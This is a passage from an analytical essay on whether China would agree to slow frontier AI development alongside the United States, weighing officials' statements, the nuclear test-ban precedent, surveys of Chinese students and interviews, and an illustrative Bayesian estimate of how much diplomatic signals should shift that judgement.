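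Like Xi, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang has warned about the danger. MIRI quotes him as saying at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Sheehan and Singer (2025), found growing concern about loss of control in the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework's drafters also warned about models spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training gives models such knowledge.

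But Chinese officials may not mean what Western readers assume. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Chinese idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" for AI. People generally use the term for any failure to reach a chosen standard of control. Even MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), concedes that China is not worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests in *MAD problem* (2026), an article in The Economist, that China's stated concerns are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad".

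Conner, Murphy and Fritz reasonably reply that the party does not need to share Western theories about AI to fear it, because a rogue system that caused chaos across the country would threaten the party's rule. They think Beijing trusts its own laboratories and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. This is plausible, but it mainly gives Beijing a reason to want the Americans to slow down. Beijing would limit its own developers only in exchange for that, so the argument supports a reciprocal deal but gives no reason to expect China to go first.

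There is little evidence that China accepts limits when others do. The main example is the Lima statement on nuclear launch, which required neither side to give up much. At the Geneva talks six months earlier, Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *MAD problem*. Optimists can answer that China has never refused an equal limit that required it to give up much, because nobody has offered it one.

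They can also point to a commentary that the state broadcaster CCTV published shortly before the September 2026 talks, which many observers read as a statement of China's conditions. CCTV wanted the two sides to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. It also wanted the United States to prove first that any rules would bind American companies equally, and suggested third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the second condition, because state prosecutors are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. That assessment is generous, since the federal government still keeps its framework for testing models secret. A government would set conditions like CCTV's whether it wanted reciprocity or a respectable excuse to refuse.

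Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says in the same Economist article that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed in the 19th century left officials wary of deals that might lock China into second place. Simon Goldstein and Salib agree that China would reject such a deal, but argue that Washington could encourage a mutual one by threatening to restrict trade.

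Zhao's objection is strong against a slowdown that preserves the American lead, but much weaker against a shared ceiling. Distrust of Washington is harder to overcome. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, talked to people from Chinese laboratories and others close to regulators in Shanghai in July 2026. They were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Inspectors could verify that American companies were currently complying, but they couldn't guarantee that the next president would keep the deal.

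Premises that are each plausible can together give only weak support for a conclusion. Someone who is 70% confident in each of the three premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 34% confident that all three are true.

### The case that China would refuse or cheat

Pessimists argue that China signs only agreements that don't require it to give anything up, declines texts that set thresholds, puts development first and would use a pause to catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

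George Chen of The Asia Group also expects China to refuse, but for a less sinister reason. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the balance of technological power, and that China does not need American permission to speed up or slow down. On this account, China might well slow down one day, but for its own reasons.

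Most of the record fits the complaint that China signs statements that demand little of it. But AI declarations demand little of any country, and the United States has signed several of the same ones, so the pattern is weak evidence about China in particular. Nuclear testing is a better guide. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. It accepted a limit on developing its weapons while it was far behind, under a treaty with a worldwide network of sensors to detect cheating. Pessimists can reply that China completed a last series of tests just before signing, that it has never ratified the treaty (nor has the United States), and that American officials have questioned its compliance. The signing is still a serious counterexample to the idea that China never accepts a limit that puts it at a disadvantage.

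The claim about thresholds rests largely on the ministerial text that China did not sign in Seoul in 2024, for reasons it did not explain. Some evidence supports the other side. *MAD problem* reports that Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of "pausing" AI development, though not when or on what terms. Several of Graylin's contacts in Shanghai said, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation, along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

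Neither of these is a commitment. Graylin sets out the sceptical view that Beijing gives up little with each opening it makes, while Washington could lose a lot. He answers in the Asia Society report that the sceptics are right about China's motives but wrong about the consequences, because even a self-interested arrangement can give each side a new way to check the other. That is a good argument for small agreements, but it does not show that China would go on to accept a large one.

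Gao Wen's remark in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" strongly supports the pessimistic view that China would not slow down if the United States did. The best evidence against that view is that China already restrains its AI companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says that Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release and that China regulates AI more than Europe does. But he also says that regulation "really hasn't slowed them down that much". China's rules therefore show that the government is willing to control its companies, but they don't show that it would accept slower progress.

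If both countries had agreed to halt, China would be cheating if it used the pause to catch up, and the remedy would be better inspections. Under a shared ceiling, catching up would be allowed, so the objection would be to China reaching parity with the United States.

Analysts also disagree about how the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models affects China's incentives. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, cites Stanford figures that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, and comments that countries do not typically agree to slow down in such circumstances. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group suggests nearly the opposite in DigiChina's forum. She writes that decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, and have begun to give it more attention as those models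 approach the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. The leader-and-laggard model of Roussel and colleagues supports Lu's view.

### The case that the question is not yet pressing

Both arguments assume that Chinese leaders see themselves in a race towards superintelligence, which several analysts doubt. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about making models efficient, spreading them through the economy and putting them into machines (Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the two countries are not converging on the same path to leadership. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Asia Society report, thinks that by pursuing a strategy of openness, Beijing implicitly rejects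 the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

Graylin, the most forceful of the group, calls it "complete BS" that China would carry on and win if the United States slowed down. He puts American spending on AI at more than a trillion dollars a year and China's at $50–80 billion. He says only one or two Chinese laboratories share the American belief that artificial general intelligence is worth betting everything on. His contacts in Shanghai defined it modestly, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and saw it as one long-term goal among several.

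Graylin's favourite evidence is that Beijing turned down Nvidia's H200 chips when Trump offered to allow their sale. He estimates that they perform about twice as well as anything Huawei makes, so a government in a hurry would have bought them. Beijing preferred to protect the market for Chinese chips.

If these analysts are right, Chinese leaders would expect to give up little by slowing down, because they are not staking the country's future on having the best model. They would also consider a slowdown pointless, because they do not expect the systems it is supposed to prevent. Graylin's evidence therefore does not fully support his conclusion. A government that is not racing for superintelligence may still see no reason to hold back its best models, particularly if it hopes they will make its factories more productive.

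The main objection is that China is racing. In an October analysis, the Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes artificial general intelligence as a top-priority project in the party's increasingly centralised planning. It traces local initiatives to 2020 and finds related targets in the State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025. Graylin cites the same plan as evidence that China cares about adoption. The two readings are compatible, since a government can want both widespread adoption and the most capable AI.

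China's priorities may also reflect its shortages. Chan lists limited access to computing power and capital among the reasons for its approach. Graylin found that for frontier training, Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. This weakens the argument based on Beijing's refusal of the H200, an older chip, because China's leading companies were using better ones elsewhere. The shortages also create a problem for negotiators, because relaxing US chip controls in return for a slowdown might remove one of the things that keep China from racing.

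Still, this view explains Beijing's silence about a slowdown better than either of the others, because a government that had thought hard about the question would probably have said more. It also fits the advice of people who know the negotiations. At a Brookings event in October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, partly because the two sides see the risks differently. Matt Sheehan suggested technical exchanges that would not immediately require binding restraint from both sides (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

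Leaders' views could change quickly, however. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist that real momentum usually comes only after a tragic accident, such as Bhopal or Chernobyl. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said the two governments might act sensibly in parallel, without an agreement, if they read the same technical papers. Analysts who look only for signed agreements could miss that kind of restraint.

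### What surveys and interviews add

Data on Chinese opinion about AI are scarce, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* notes. Published in 2024, it asked students at Tsinghua and other elite universities about AI risk. About 61% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while 26% thought it would be safe regardless of the level of cooperation (*Survey*). The students worried most about surveillance, then misinformation, then existential risk.

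Some of these students may advise the government one day, and most of them do not regard cooperation as an American trick. But they do not set policy, and students at elite universities are not typical of the public. It is also much easier to agree that cooperation is necessary than to agree to slow Chinese companies down.

The interview evidence comes from people closer to power but is less systematic. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, met party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in Beijing before the May 2026 summit. He writes in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) that they raised the same complaints in the same order: export controls, limits on renting computing power abroad, and the blacklisting of companies. They then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. Many of the officials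 he met understood that a dangerous AI could threaten both countries. But when Beall mentioned that Washington and Moscow had eventually learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons, one of them replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Beall wants to tighten export controls and Graylin disagrees, so it is significant that both heard more about the controls than about anything else. Neither gives numbers, and people who agree to meet visiting Americans are likely to be unusually open to cooperation or to have a message to deliver. The same caution applies to an expert's observation in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that many specialists in both countries share similar concerns.

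*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese AI experts about the risks and the best remedies. It predicts that their answers will be contradictory, with no clear majority for now, but that their views will converge as the dangers become more obvious. The survey would be more useful if it also asked the Chinese experts whether they would support a slowdown that bound both countries, and on what terms.

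### How much a signature proves

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why people can disagree so much about the same record. Suppose there is a 30% chance that China is *willing*, meaning that it would accept a verifiable slowdown once the United States accepted comparable limits. How much a piece of evidence should change that estimate depends on how much more likely a willing government would be to produce it than an unwilling one.

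Suppose there is a 30% chance that China would be willing to slow down if the United States did, and that willing governments sign a declaration like Bletchley 95% of the time and unwilling ones 85%. In 100 such cases, 28.5 willing governments and 59.5 unwilling ones would sign on average. About 32% of those 88 signers would be willing, so China's signature would raise the estimated chance that it is willing by two percentage points.

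| Evidence | If willing | If unwilling | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a declaration without limits | 95% | 85% | 32% |
| Accepts inspections | 50% | 5% | 81% |
| Rejects a call that offers no deal | 60% | 95% | 21% |

These inputs are illustrative, and people on each side would dispute some of them. An optimist might say that a government unwilling to slow down had only a 60% chance of signing at Bletchley, because signing meant conceding that frontier AI could be catastrophic. The signature would then raise the probability that China would slow down from 30% to 40%. A pessimist who thinks China signs any statement that requires nothing of it would put the chance of signing near 100% whether or not the government was willing, so the signature would barely change the estimate.

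China's five signatures are not independent evidence that it would slow down. If China signed all five because signing committed it to little, the fifth adds very little to the first. If they were independent, and each was 95% likely if China would slow down and 85% likely if it would not, together they would raise the probability that it would slow down from 30% to 43%.

The most important dispute is over the 60% in the last row, the chance that a government willing to slow down would still have rejected the call in September 2026. The foreign ministry was replying to a company executive, not to an American offer, so that chance might well be 90%, in which case the estimate falls only to 29%. Someone who thinks a willing government would have used the occasion to hint at its terms will choose a figure below 60% and give the rejection more weight.

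Agreeing to inspections would be much stronger evidence, depending on how thorough the inspections were. If inspectors could easily miss a secret data centre, an unwilling government might accept them 25% of the time and plan to cheat. Acceptance would then raise the 30% estimate to only 46%. With the figures in the table, a refusal would lower the estimate from 30% to 18%. Nobody has made China the offer.

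Analysts who think the question is not yet pressing would object to the calculation itself, since it assumes China is already either willing or unwilling to slow down. If Xi has not decided, the 30% figure is a forecast of what he would choose when an offer came, and an accident or a much stronger model could suddenly change it.

The starting figure is also disputable, but it matters less than one might expect. A signature would move a sceptic from 10% to 11% and an optimist from 60% to 63%. If China accepted inspections, the figures in the table would move the sceptic to 53% and the optimist to 94%.
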